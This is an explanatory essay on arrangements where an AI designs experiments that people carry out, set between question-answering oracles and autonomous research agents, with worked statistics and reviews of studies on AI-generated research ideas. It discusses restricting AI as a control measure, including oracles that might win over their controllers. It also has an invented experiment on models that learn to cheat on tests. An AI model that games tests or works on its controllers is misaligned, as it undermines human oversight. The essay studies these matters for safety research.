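# AI-designed experiments run by humans, between question-answering oracles and autonomous research agents

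## An AI that designs experiments and people who run them

In a human-executed loop, an AI designs experiments, people run them and report the results, and the AI designs the next ones. The loop lies between two better-known arrangements, the oracle, which is an AI that only answers questions, and the research agent, which is an AI that writes and runs its own code. The loop is most interesting for AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Much of that research is experimental, so an AI that never learns the results can contribute only part of it. But an AI that runs experiments freely is one of the things alignment researchers worry about.

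In one turn of the loop, a team might want to know whether a language model that learns to cheat on programming tests also becomes less honest elsewhere. The team gives an AI this question and a description of the team's code and computers. The AI proposes a fine-tuning experiment, which trains an existing model a little further on a small, chosen set of examples. The team would train three copies of a small model: one on cheating solutions, one on honest solutions to the same problems, and one on cheating solutions to prompts that openly ask for cheating. It would then ask all three the same 500 questions unrelated to programming and count the false statements in their answers.

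A researcher reads the proposal, decides it is worth a day's work, writes the training script, picks the settings it left open and launches the runs. One crashes overnight and she restarts it. The next afternoon she pastes three percentages and two lines of comment into the conversation, and the AI proposes a follow-up experiment to test how many cheating examples it takes to produce the effect, if there is one.

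That case is invented, but AI models have written many real proposals for fine-tuning experiments. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models write hundreds of them, aimed at improving mathematical skill rather than alignment. One, from Claude-4.5-Sonnet, describes in a single sentence a training method that finds the parts of a prompt that contributed most to a correct answer and strengthens the updates for those parts. A program, not a person, then turned each idea into code and ran it.

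The proposer is the AI that designs the experiments, and the executor is the person, program or other AI that carries them out. A round is one turn of the loop, from proposal to returned results, and it may contain many experiments run in parallel. A batch is the set of experiments that the AI proposes together in one round, before it knows any of their results. The batch was three training runs in the invented case, and 50 or 80 ideas in the search that Si and colleagues set up. Execution feedback is everything that running an experiment returns, including error messages, logs, intermediate outputs and final scores. The researcher above passed on only the final scores and withheld the rest, including the crash.

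### Oracle, loop and agent on one scale

An oracle is an AI restricted to answering questions, so it can act on the world only through its answers. A research agent writes and runs code itself, reads the output and decides what to do next. The human-executed loop falls between them on four questions.

| | Oracle | Human-executed loop | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experiment? | People, perhaps with the AI's advice | The AI, subject to a person's agreement | The AI |
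| Who runs it? | People | People | The AI, or a program that acts on its code |
| Who sees the raw output? | People | People, who pass on some of it | The AI, and people if they look |
| Who decides when to stop? | People | People, perhaps with the AI's advice | The AI, within limits that people set |

An AI that proposes experiments for people to run still technically fits the definition of an oracle, because it only produces text. But people who consult an oracle are free to ignore its answers, whereas the people in this arrangement have agreed to run most of the experiments the AI proposes and report the results back to it. How close the arrangement is to an oracle or an autonomous agent therefore depends on how people treat the proposals. A researcher who rejects nine proposals in ten is using the AI as an oracle, while one who runs every proposal without reviewing it has in effect built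 a slow agent.

Real systems also fall between the columns. *The AI Scientist*, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), is given a maximum number of runs and told to plan its experiments before starting. After each change it makes to the code, a fixed command runs the experiment. The AI does not type that command, but no person is involved between the change and its result, so the system belongs with the research agents. The automated alignment researchers that Anthropic has set to work on failures such as deception belong there too. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) comes closer to the middle column. It recruited qualified researchers to carry out ideas written by AI and ideas written by people, but left the use of outcomes to improve later ideas for future work.

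Having an AI design experiments that people run, as in the middle column, is an unusual stage on the way to automation. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, includes a five-level scale for handing experiments over to AI. At level 1 people design and launch everything. At level 2 the AI launches experiments from fixed templates, and at level 3 it starts to design routine ones. None of the levels has the AI design experiments for people to launch. That ordering makes sense if the goal is to save labour, because launching a templated run is easier to automate than designing an experiment. The human-executed loop automates the harder task while people still do the easier one, so it requires labour that automation could save. The reason for using it has to be something other than convenience, and it comes from the history of the oracle idea.

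### Where the oracle idea came from

The *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum long concerned with AI risk, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the term. The standard early treatment is *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012). It argues that a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, would have great power to steer the future by goals that might be flawed. Fixing those goals had proved harder than expected, and restricting what the system can do seemed more tractable. The paper defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". It examines physical confinement, the risk that the system might win over the people controlling it, and which questions would be safe to ask. It concludes that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

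Bostrom returned to oracles in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which also discusses genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue open-ended aims. An oracle can be as simple as a device that answers yes or no. One that could handle any question in ordinary language would be about as hard to build as general AI, because the restriction limits its output and not its intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers rather than a general-purpose agent.

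An obvious question to ask such a machine is how to align a more powerful one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out the fullest recent version of this plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI", which builds theories to explain data, assigns probabilities to them and answers questions, without pursuing goals of its own. One of its three intended uses is to help people build smarter AI more safely, a task they consider especially dangerous to give to agents. They argue that designing good experiments does not require human-like agency, because probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs. The intuition is that a system that gives odds on rival theories can also work out which measurement would best distinguish them. If they are right, an AI could propose good experiments without being able to run them or wanting to.

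*Can we safely automate alignment research*, by Joe Carlsmith, argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that people are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up the building of more capable systems while safety work still depends on human labour, the safety work will probably fall behind. Carlsmith therefore sets an intermediate target of AI that safely performs the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. His argument supports giving research to AI, but it also counts against any arrangement that needs people for every experiment, including one where AI designs the experiments and people run them.

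### Why answers alone do not settle alignment questions

Some alignment research, which Carlsmith calls conceptual, consists of argument. It includes developing threat models, criticising strategies that nobody can yet test, and clarifying what agency is. People judge such work by thinking about it and debating it, and no later result settles their disagreements. An oracle could contribute to this work without any experiments, but it would be hard to tell whether its contributions were good.

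Most current work is what Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science. Researchers test whether a training method makes a model less likely to cheat, flatter its users or pretend to share its developers' aims. They test whether a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels learns what the supervisor meant or copies its mistakes, and whether an interpretability tool, which inspects a network's internal workings, can find a flaw that someone planted. The results depend on how a particular network behaves after training. That behaviour emerges from its training data and millions or billions of adjusted numbers, so nobody can work it out just from knowing how the network was trained. Comparing fields by their access to experiment, Carlsmith remarks that neuroscientists make slower progress partly because they can experiment on the brain only to a limited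 extent. An alignment researcher restricted to questions and answers would be even more limited.

The forum post *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* describes many alignment tasks as ordinary software and machine-learning engineering, such as writing and debugging large code bases, using computing power, and securing good training data.

It is fair to object that a sufficiently capable oracle could predict the outcome of a run, which would make the run unnecessary. Perhaps one day it could, for some experiments. The trouble is that somebody has to find out how good its predictions are, and the oracle literature itself shows why that leads back to the laboratory. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a "counterfactual oracle" that earns a reward only on the rare occasions when its answer stays hidden from everyone. On those occasions an automatic judge waits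 for the true value and scores the hidden answer against it. In symbols the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, I equals 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule. Their own example is the question of whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, whenever the answer stays hidden, somebody really tests the treatment. Put a training method in place of the treatment and the requirement is the same: the oracle learns to predict training runs only if people or machines perform training runs.

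*The Ideation-Execution Gap* suggests a variant in which a model trained on past outcomes estimates how well a new idea would do. This could reduce the number of runs, especially for ideas close to ones already tried. The estimates would be least reliable for ideas unlike any in its training data, which are often the ones worth proposing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a scheme that is probably the closest the older oracle literature comes to a human-executed loop. An oracle picks the most promising research project from a list. People fund its choice and another project drawn at random, and the oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice turns out. But people write the list, so the oracle doesn't design the projects, and it must optimise only the reward for its next answer. That condition suits a research programme badly, because an experiment's value often lies in the later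 experiments it makes possible.

### Showing results to a model and training it on them

An AI that proposes experiments can use their results in two ways. The first is in-context use, as in the invented case, where the researcher pasted three percentages into a conversation. The results influenced the AI's next proposal only because they were part of the text it was given, and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, did not change. The second is to train the AI on the results, which makes proposals that turned out well more likely in future, and this change lasts beyond the conversation.

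Si and colleagues built both. In their in-context version, a fixed model writes a first batch of ideas and an automatic executor tests them. The model then writes the next batch from two kinds of prompt. One kind contains earlier ideas that beat the baseline, with instructions to write variants that combine their strengths. The other contains a random sample of earlier ideas, as many as fit, with instructions to write something entirely different. The prompts are split evenly at first, and the share for variants grows as the search goes on. A person could replace the automatic executor if the batches were smaller.

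In their training version, the score of each executed idea serves as a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the proposer's weights to make high-scoring ideas more likely. To improve a fine-tuning method, each update used 256 ideas running in parallel on 256 graphics processors. Forty such updates come to roughly 10,000 experiments. No research group could implement that many by hand, so when people run the experiments, the proposer can in practice use the results only in context. A possible exception is a laboratory that collects results for years and then trains on them.

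The two forms also carry different information. A model that reads its results can use a log, a plot description or a researcher's remark that the loss curve looked strange. The training set-up in Si and colleagues reduced each experiment to one number and gave zero to any idea whose code failed, so a promising idea with a bug scored the same as a worthless one. Training also optimises the AI to produce good outcomes, so the incentive problems in the oracle literature, which mostly models the oracle as a reward maximiser, apply more directly to training.

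### What decides whether the compromise works

Whether people should run an AI's experiments depends on four quantities. One is latency, the time between the AI proposing an experiment and receiving the result, which limits the number of rounds. If each round must finish before the next begins, a 12-week project has room for 12 rounds if each takes a week, or 84 if each takes a day.

Handling time is the number of hours people spend reading, implementing, launching, checking and reporting one experiment. It limits throughput, the number of experiments completed per week. A researcher who has 30 hours a week and spends six on each experiment can finish only five, however many the AI proposes. Latency and handling time can differ widely, since a three-day training run may need an hour of attention and a ten-minute run may need a day of programming. Larger batches help with latency because many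 experiments share one wait, but they do little to reduce handling time unless the experiments share code.

The completeness of the report is the share of the execution feedback that reaches the AI. In the invented case, the overnight crash may have been a hardware fault or a sign that training on cheating solutions was unstable. The AI couldn't ask which it was, because it didn't know about the crash.

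The last quantity is the safety gained, which is the only one that can justify the other three. The right comparison is with a supervised research agent. Carlsmith describes one such set-up, in which automated research goes ahead while people evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. Human execution has to prevent harm that this kind of oversight would miss and that is serious enough to justify slower research.

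## Turning an AI's proposal into an experiment someone can run

A proposal needs more detail when someone other than its author will carry it out. A researcher running her own experiment settles small questions as they come up, guided by what she wants to find out. A model that writes both the idea and the code, as in a benchmark by Si and colleagues, may well fill gaps in the proposal consistently too. A person running an AI's proposal has only the text to go on, and although she can ask the AI questions, she will ask only about the gaps she notices.

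Suppose the AI in the invented case had proposed only to fine-tune a small model on solutions that cheat on programming tests, and to check against a suitable baseline whether it becomes less honest in general. A competent researcher could start on that today, but three competent researchers would run three different experiments. The first compares the result with the model before fine-tuning, and so can't separate the effect of training on cheating from the effect of training on any code. The second measures honesty with 50 questions, too few to detect a moderate change. The third trains so lightly that the model never learns to cheat, then reports that training on cheating doesn't make a model less honest in general.

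### What a runnable proposal contains

A runnable version fixes nine things in advance. The figures here are invented.

| Part | Runnable version |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Training on cheating solutions raises the rate of false statements on unrelated questions by at least 5 percentage points, compared with training on honest solutions |
| Method | Fine-tune three copies of one named 3-billion-parameter model: A on cheating solutions, B on honest solutions to the same problems, C on cheating solutions to prompts that openly ask for cheating |
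| Data | 2,000 problems from a named set, each with a solution that merely prints the expected outputs and an honest one that passes hidden tests |
| Baseline (the comparison for the result) | Copy B; also report the untrained model |
| Metric | Share of 500 listed factual questions that the model answers falsely; "I don't know" counts as not false; a named model grades against reference answers, and a person checks 50 of the grades |
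| Hyperparameters (training settings chosen in advance) | Learning rate 0.00001, 16 examples per update, two passes through the data |
| Compute budget | At most nine training runs of one hour each on one graphics processor |
| Stopping rule | Stop if copy A cheats on fewer than half of 100 new problems. If A exceeds B by 2 to 8 points, train two more sets of copies with new random seeds and average the results; otherwise stop after the first set |
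| What each outcome would mean | Only A above B: unrequested cheating lowers honesty. A and C above B: cheating examples lower honesty even when the prompt asks for them. Neither above B by 5 points: any effect is smaller than the one proposed |

The 5-point threshold suits a test of 500 questions. If a model answers about 20% of the questions falsely, the standard error of that rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points. If the two copies' errors are independent, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 1.8 × √2 ≈ 2.5 points, so a true gap of 5 points is two standard errors. With 50 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 8 points, and a 5-point gap would be hard to distinguish from chance. The check on copy A is there to catch training too light to teach the model to cheat, which is the problem that misled the third researcher. Honest answers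 from such a model would not be evidence for or against the hypothesis.

Published templates cover most of these parts. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) includes a prompt for expanding a brief idea into a problem statement, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan, in enough detail for a student to follow. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a program that turns an idea into a specification with a falsifiable hypothesis, data, baselines, metrics, risks and expected outcomes. Fixing these before any result exists leaves less room to justify the design afterwards and exposes designs whose metric could not distinguish support from refutation. The list has no compute budget or stopping rule. An executor needs both, or she has to decide for herself how much time the question deserves.

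Before accepting a proposal, a team could check it for gaps with yes-or-no questions like those in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026). To compare AI plans with human ones, the paper breaks a reference plan into questions, each about one decision and answerable from the candidate plan alone. If nobody can tell from a proposal which model grades the answers, for example, the team would send it back for revision.

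It is less settled how much detail to demand, and the main disagreement is over hyperparameters. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tests whether a description is complete by taking specifications of successfully reproduced papers and removing one critical detail at a time. Its instructions count algorithm steps, data preparation, the computation of the metric and the wording of prompts as critical, but exclude ordinary learning rates, epoch counts and random seeds as too minor. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set a stricter standard for the automated alignment researchers at Anthropic. Before training anything, each agent must write a "mini-paper" that describes the training objective, the data and how the agent built it, and the training settings. A second model rejects the mini-paper if it omits anything needed to reproduce the run, including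 a hyperparameter.

The right standard probably depends on the question. If the aim is to see whether one method clearly beats another, an executor can choose a sensible learning rate from experience. But in the cheating experiment, the learning rate and the number of passes determine how strongly the model learns to cheat, so they are part of what the experiment tests. Experiments on a model's behaviour also need other details to be exact. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the exact version of an open model, any compression of its weights, and every prompt word for word, because small changes in wording or format can change what a model does.

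A team does not have to write all nine parts from scratch each time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave every method the same budget, about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and ended each agent's search after 48 hours or when its scores levelled off. They also froze each mini-paper before any result came in and published it unchanged with the result. Teams that have humans run the experiments could adopt both practices with little extra work.

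### How AI ideas fared when researchers ran them

*The Ideation-Execution Gap*, by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang of Stanford University, provides the most direct evidence on what happens when people run an AI's proposals. The ideas came from their earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), in which expert reviewers judged an AI's ideas more novel than those of human experts and slightly less feasible. The AI was an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics including bias, factuality and safety, and both the experts and the AI had to propose ideas that were feasible within three months.

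Each participant named preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. Of the 66 researchers who started, 43 finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones. They had three months to complete the project and hand in their code and a paper of at least four pages. On average, they spent 93.7 hours on an AI idea and 112.6 on a human one. 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

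The table gives the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after execution. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Si, Hashimoto and Yang corrected the p-values for testing several scores at once.

| Score | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | p for the difference in drops | p for the difference after execution |
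|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 0.025 | 0.586 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.001 | 0.175 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.003 | 0.266 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.004 | 0.175 |

AI ideas lost significantly more than human ideas on all four scores, but this does not establish that they ended up worse. They scored lower on every measure after execution, but none of those differences is significant when each idea counts once, which gives 43 data points. When every review counts separately, which gives 181 data points, human ideas are significantly better on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and the overall score, though not on novelty. Counting by idea is safer because several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. Si, Hashimoto and Yang concluded that they lacked the statistical power to confirm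 their preregistered hypothesis that human and AI ideas would score differently after execution.

The well-supported finding is that reviewers overrated the AI's ideas when they saw only the proposals. Their comments suggest this happened because many of them assumed an idea would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After the experiments were run, reviewers could see when a method barely improved on a simple prompt, used too much computing power, or had not been compared with well-known alternatives.

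For a team choosing which proposals to run, the weak correlation between scores before and after execution matters as much as the drop. For overall scores, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few ideas, but they give little reason to think that a researcher can predict which proposals will succeed by reading them.

### What the executors changed

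Participants could change experimental details but not the proposed method. They recorded every change they wanted to make, and Si, Hashimoto and Yang checked the records. The researchers stopped one project and excluded it from the analysis because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent parts of the method.

Executors made an average of 3.1 changes to each AI idea and 2.9 to each human idea, but the kinds of change differed more. In the 24 AI ideas, they made 18 changes to datasets and 13 to metrics, compared with 11 and 5 in the 19 human ideas. They changed prompt wording less often in the AI ideas, 7 times compared with 13. The AI seems to have written out its prompts more fully than people did, but more often chosen data and metrics that the executor had to replace.

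Some of those choices could not have worked. One AI idea relied on a nonexistent set of ethical dilemmas, and another on two datasets that lacked the speaker information it needed. A third included a baseline that requires access to a model's internals, but the models were available only through a paid interface. To evaluate a method for reducing stereotypes, the AI had chosen factual accuracy as the main metric. The executor replaced it with the rate of detected bias, which changed the research question.

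Six AI ideas, a quarter of the total, called for people to rate the model's output, but the executors switched to automatic scoring to save time and money. They did not make this change to any human idea. One of the six AI ideas proposed testing whether role-play prompts make a model's answers fit different cultures better, with native speakers and cultural experts as judges. Reviewers of the proposal had singled out those judges as a strength. The executor used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished project objected that without human ratings it was hard to know whether the answers had really improved. Even without the six ideas, the effectiveness score of AI ideas fell by 1.92 points, compared with 0.05 for human ideas, so the switch to automatic scoring does not explain the overall result.

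Even a detailed plan leaves many decisions to the executor. Adaptive Contextual Pruning, an idea proposed by an AI, drops the less relevant passages of a long document while a model summarises it. The plan for testing it has eight steps, with baselines, metrics and sample prompts. One sample prompt is an instruction to cut the text to "[X] tokens" (the word fragments that models read), but the plan gives a value for X only in an illustration. The plan lists three possible datasets, and the executor used one. It specifies GPT-4 as the main model, but the executor used the smaller GPT-4o-mini and dropped several open models that could not produce output in the required format. The plan also includes a baseline that selects passages by keyword search, but the finished paper omits it.

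The result was close to a tie, and the paper reports it inconsistently. According to the text, the method scored 27.24 on a measure of word overlap, slightly above the 27.03 for the version that reads the whole document. In the results table, the whole-document version has 27.43, and 27.03 belongs to a different baseline. An AI that received only the text would start its next round with the mistaken belief that the method had won.

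None of this was careless execution. Reviewers rated how faithfully each project followed the original idea at 6.4 out of 10 for AI ideas and 6.5 for human ones, where a 6 means the core idea is intact but the implementation and set-up have some notable changes. So even a careful executor partly redesigns the experiment, and the AI has to be told what she actually ran. If the AI proposed native speakers as judges, the executor used an automatic judge instead, and the AI learns only that the method brought no improvement, it will attribute the failure to the method, when the automatic judge may have missed an improvement.

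The simplest remedy is to return the specification with the results, marking each part that changed and giving the reason. Chen, Wen and Kirchner enforce a similar match by having a monitor reject any method whose code differs materially from its mini-paper. When a person runs the experiment, correcting the document is usually more sensible than forbidding the change.

The reasons for changing a proposal are worth recording along with the changes. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) used researchers' own annotations and papers to trace how the ideas behind eight research projects developed. In each project, a particular result or paper prompted the decisive change, which affected one part of the idea. They also gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each containing the version researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. Reading only the text, the judge preferred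 the rewrite in ten pairs. If the people running an experiment don't tell the AI why they changed its plan, it could make the same mistake and restore a more attractive version that they had already found unworkable.

### What newer models propose

All those scores and changes are for a 2024 model's ideas about prompting, which are cheaper to test than ideas that need training runs. Research from 2026 covers newer models, but much of it evaluates ideas without carrying them out.

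*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers researchers published in 2026. It measured how often at least one proposal shared a paper's problem, motivation, approach or research plan. The human baseline was how similar the 2026 papers were to one another, and the six models averaged 18% of that baseline.

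The AI proposals resembled human papers most in the problem they addressed and least in their research plan. In the area of automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with an assigned topic matched the problem of 3.35% of the human papers but the research plan of only 0.09%. When the human papers were compared with one another, the corresponding rates were 19.10% and 2.99%. Because an unusual plan can still be a good one, Zhong and colleagues also asked 11 experienced reviewers to score 192 documents without telling them which were AI proposals. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored lower than the papers by 4 points on presentation, 12 on feasibility and 20 on expected success. Proposals with no human counterpart scored 26 points lower on expected success, which is evidence against their being good ideas that people had overlooked.

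This looks like the pattern in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, with well-written proposals and doubtful experiments, but the evidence is weaker. Nobody ran the proposals, and forecasts of success proved unreliable in that paper. The comparison also favours people, because the work in the published papers had already been carried out. Reviewers recognised 86% of the proposals as AI-written, which may have affected their scores. The models from Anthropic and Google, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were small, so the results are little evidence of what the best systems can propose.

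Newer models also favour ideas that combine existing work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the titles and abstracts of the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas were meant to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of the ideas in the papers. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas and 5.1% of human ones. In a closer look at two of the models, 0.9% of their ideas replaced one component with another, compared with 9.1% of human ideas.

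A preference for proposals that combine methods makes more work for whoever runs the experiment. An experiment that replaces one component has an obvious baseline in the original system, but one that combines two methods needs a comparison with each method alone. Without those comparisons, nobody can tell which method was responsible if the combination does well. A team could reasonably require both comparisons in every such proposal.

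Vagueness seems easier to overcome. Chen, Zhao and Cohan had another model rate, from 0 to 3, how precisely each idea identified the mechanism or obstacle it addressed. Human ideas averaged 2.56, compared with 2.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.34 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.76 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Claude's score is more impressive because the human ideas came from finished papers and had the benefit of hindsight. Reasoning at length before answering did not broaden the range of Qwen3-8B's ideas, but raised the share that connected separate lines of work from 49.7% to 71.1%.

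If models could pick out their own best proposals, the people running experiments would waste less time. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (2026) on 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers about the better proposal in 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50% and they estimated that another researcher would agree in 77%. The uncertainty is about 10 points either way for each model, and the test measures agreement with people's preferences, not success in the laboratory. For now, the results give little support for letting the AI choose what people run. Baig and colleagues also found that researchers sometimes disagreed because one of them had misread a proposal, which is a good argument for plain writing and a fixed format.

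The strongest result for newer models comes from experiments run by machines. Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas for reducing alignment failures from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. They implemented the ideas faithfully and scored them on the same tests as the methods from their automated researchers, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed ideas. But each human idea was tried only once and could not be revised after scoring, while the best automated method was the best of roughly 150. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. If humans ran the experiments, the AI would be in a position much closer to that of the 28 researchers, with a handful of attempts and a long wait for each score.

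## The delay in each round and the number of rounds needed

The wait for a score has six parts. The AI designs the experiment, the proposal waits until a person is free, the person implements it, the experiment runs, the result waits until someone reads it, and the person reports it to the AI. In the invented case of the model that learns to cheat on programming tests, one round might take the following hours, which are also invented.

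| Part of the round | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The AI writes the proposal just before 5 on Monday afternoon | 0.2 |
| Waiting for a person | The researcher has gone home and reads it at 9 on Tuesday | 16 |
| Implementation | She writes the training script and launches the runs at 5 | 8 |
| The run | Three one-hour training runs, one of which crashes and has to run again | 4 |
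| Waiting for someone to read the result | She finds the crash at 9 on Wednesday, restarts the run and is in a meeting when it ends | 16 |
| Reporting | She checks the answers and pastes three percentages into the conversation | 1 |

The round takes about 45 hours. The graphics processor runs for four of those hours, and for 32 of them a proposal or a result waits for the researcher.

Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2022), in *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, found a similar imbalance in computational chemistry. They timed a researcher who used simulations to calculate how strongly a fragment of a molecule binds to a metal surface. The hands-on tasks, such as building structures, writing input files and collecting results, took the researcher 49 minutes in all and software about 15 seconds. Noticing that a job had stopped and resubmitting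 it took the researcher about nine hours. The nine-hour figure comes from a simulation of a million jobs, each of which waited until the researcher's next check, so it depends on how often researchers check their jobs in the evening.

A researcher who never looks outside office hours causes a longer wait. Suppose she works from 9 to 5 on weekdays and a result is equally likely to arrive at any hour of the week. The week then has four overnight gaps of 16 hours and a weekend gap of 64. A result that arrives in a gap waits for half its length on average, so the average wait over all results is

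(4 × 16 × 8 + 64 × 32) / 168 ≈ 15 hours.

The weekend accounts for four-fifths of this. Two quick checks, at 9 on Saturday and at 9 on Sunday, would cut the average to about seven hours.

The AI's own work is usually a small part of the delay, but it can become the largest when data arrive quickly. *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system for psychology experiments that collected answers from 40 online participants in 25 to 48 minutes. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a different system, in which the AI needed an average of 17 hours of processing per psychology study. That included analysing the data and writing the paper, so the design alone took less.

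### What office hours cost for short and long runs

An agent that runs its own code removes both waits and shortens the hands-on work, but the run takes as long as before. How much having people run the experiments slows the work therefore depends on the length of the run. In the illustrative comparison below, a person and an agent each run one experiment at a time. The person spends 30 minutes handling each experiment and works five eight-hour days a week. The agent spends 6 minutes on each and takes no breaks.

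| Length of run | Person, experiments per week | Agent, experiments per week | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 65 | 916 | 14 |
| 90 minutes | 20 | 105 | 5 |
| 48 hours | 3 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

Having a person instead of an agent run the experiments greatly reduces the number completed when runs are short, but barely reduces it when they are long. With five-minute runs, the person needs 35 minutes per experiment and fits 13 into a day, while the agent needs 11 minutes and can work all 168 hours of the week. With 48-hour runs, the person starts one every Monday, Wednesday and Friday morning, and the last finishes over the weekend.

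Most of the fivefold difference for 90-minute runs comes from the agent working nights and weekends, since a full week has 4.2 times as many hours as a working week. The agent's shorter handling time adds only a factor of 1.25. If the AI has proposed several experiments in advance, a simple queue that starts the next run at night could make up part of the difference without letting the AI run anything.

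Many alignment experiments fall in the range where the loss is large. On the same assumptions, a person using the 30-minute training runs of Chen, Wen and Kirchner would complete 40 experiments a week, and an agent would complete 280.

The example may understate what agents can do with short runs. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch software has an agent run five-minute training experiments one after another. *How to Run Karpathy's Autoresearch on Vast H100s* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out graphics processors, gives a figure of about 100 experiments a night on one processor. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs in the cloud, reports about ten an hour, which leaves about a minute between runs.

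The estimate of 30 minutes for the person's work, however, is for rounds where the code already exists and only the settings change. For projects like those in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, which took more than two working weeks on average, waiting overnight for a result would add little to the total time.

### Running experiments in batches

Two equations connect the delay to the amount of research a team can do:

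total time = number of rounds × latency per round

number of experiments = number of rounds × batch size

If a round takes two days, 48 experiments take 96 days when run one at a time, but 12 days when run in six batches of eight. This assumes that the team has enough processors and that the eight experiments in each batch share most of their code, so that a round still takes two days.

The AI cannot use the results of some experiments in a batch to design others in the same batch. Suppose that training on 2,000 cheating solutions did make the model less honest, and the AI now has to find the smallest number that has this effect, to within 125. The answer lies in one of 16 ranges. If the AI tests the middle value each time, every result halves the number of ranges left, so four experiments are enough, but they take four rounds. To get the answer in a single round, the AI has to test all 15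 boundaries between the ranges at once.

| Rounds | Experiments per round | Total experiments | Time at two days per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 days |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 days |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 2 days |

Two rounds are a good compromise here because they halve the time with two extra experiments. The figures hold only if every experiment gives a clear answer and adding more cheating solutions never makes the effect disappear. If the results were noisy, all three plans would need repeated runs.

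Batches can also reveal effects that a one-at-a-time search tends to miss, such as two settings that help only together. SkyPilot gave an AI agent 16 graphics processors for Karpathy's task, and the agent submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours. It tested 10 to 13 combinations of settings at a time, whereas an agent with one processor makes one change, keeps it if the score improves, and tries another. In one batch, the SkyPilot agent tried six model sizes, saw the trend and chose the best.

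The agent reached the same best score nine times as fast with 16 processors as with one. It also ran about nine times as many experiments per hour, so batching seems to have wasted few extra experiments. However, the company was testing its own product, and every experiment in the task returned the same kind of score.

### How few rounds can be enough when the options are fixed

Statisticians have worked out how many rounds are needed in a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. There is a fixed list of K options, and each trial tries one of them and returns a noisy score. After T trials, the regret is the total score lost by not choosing the best option every time:

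regret = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

Here μ* is the average score of the best option, and μ₁ to μ_T are the average scores of the options chosen in trials 1 to T. In the batched version, the trials are divided into M rounds, and the choices in each round can use only the results of earlier rounds.

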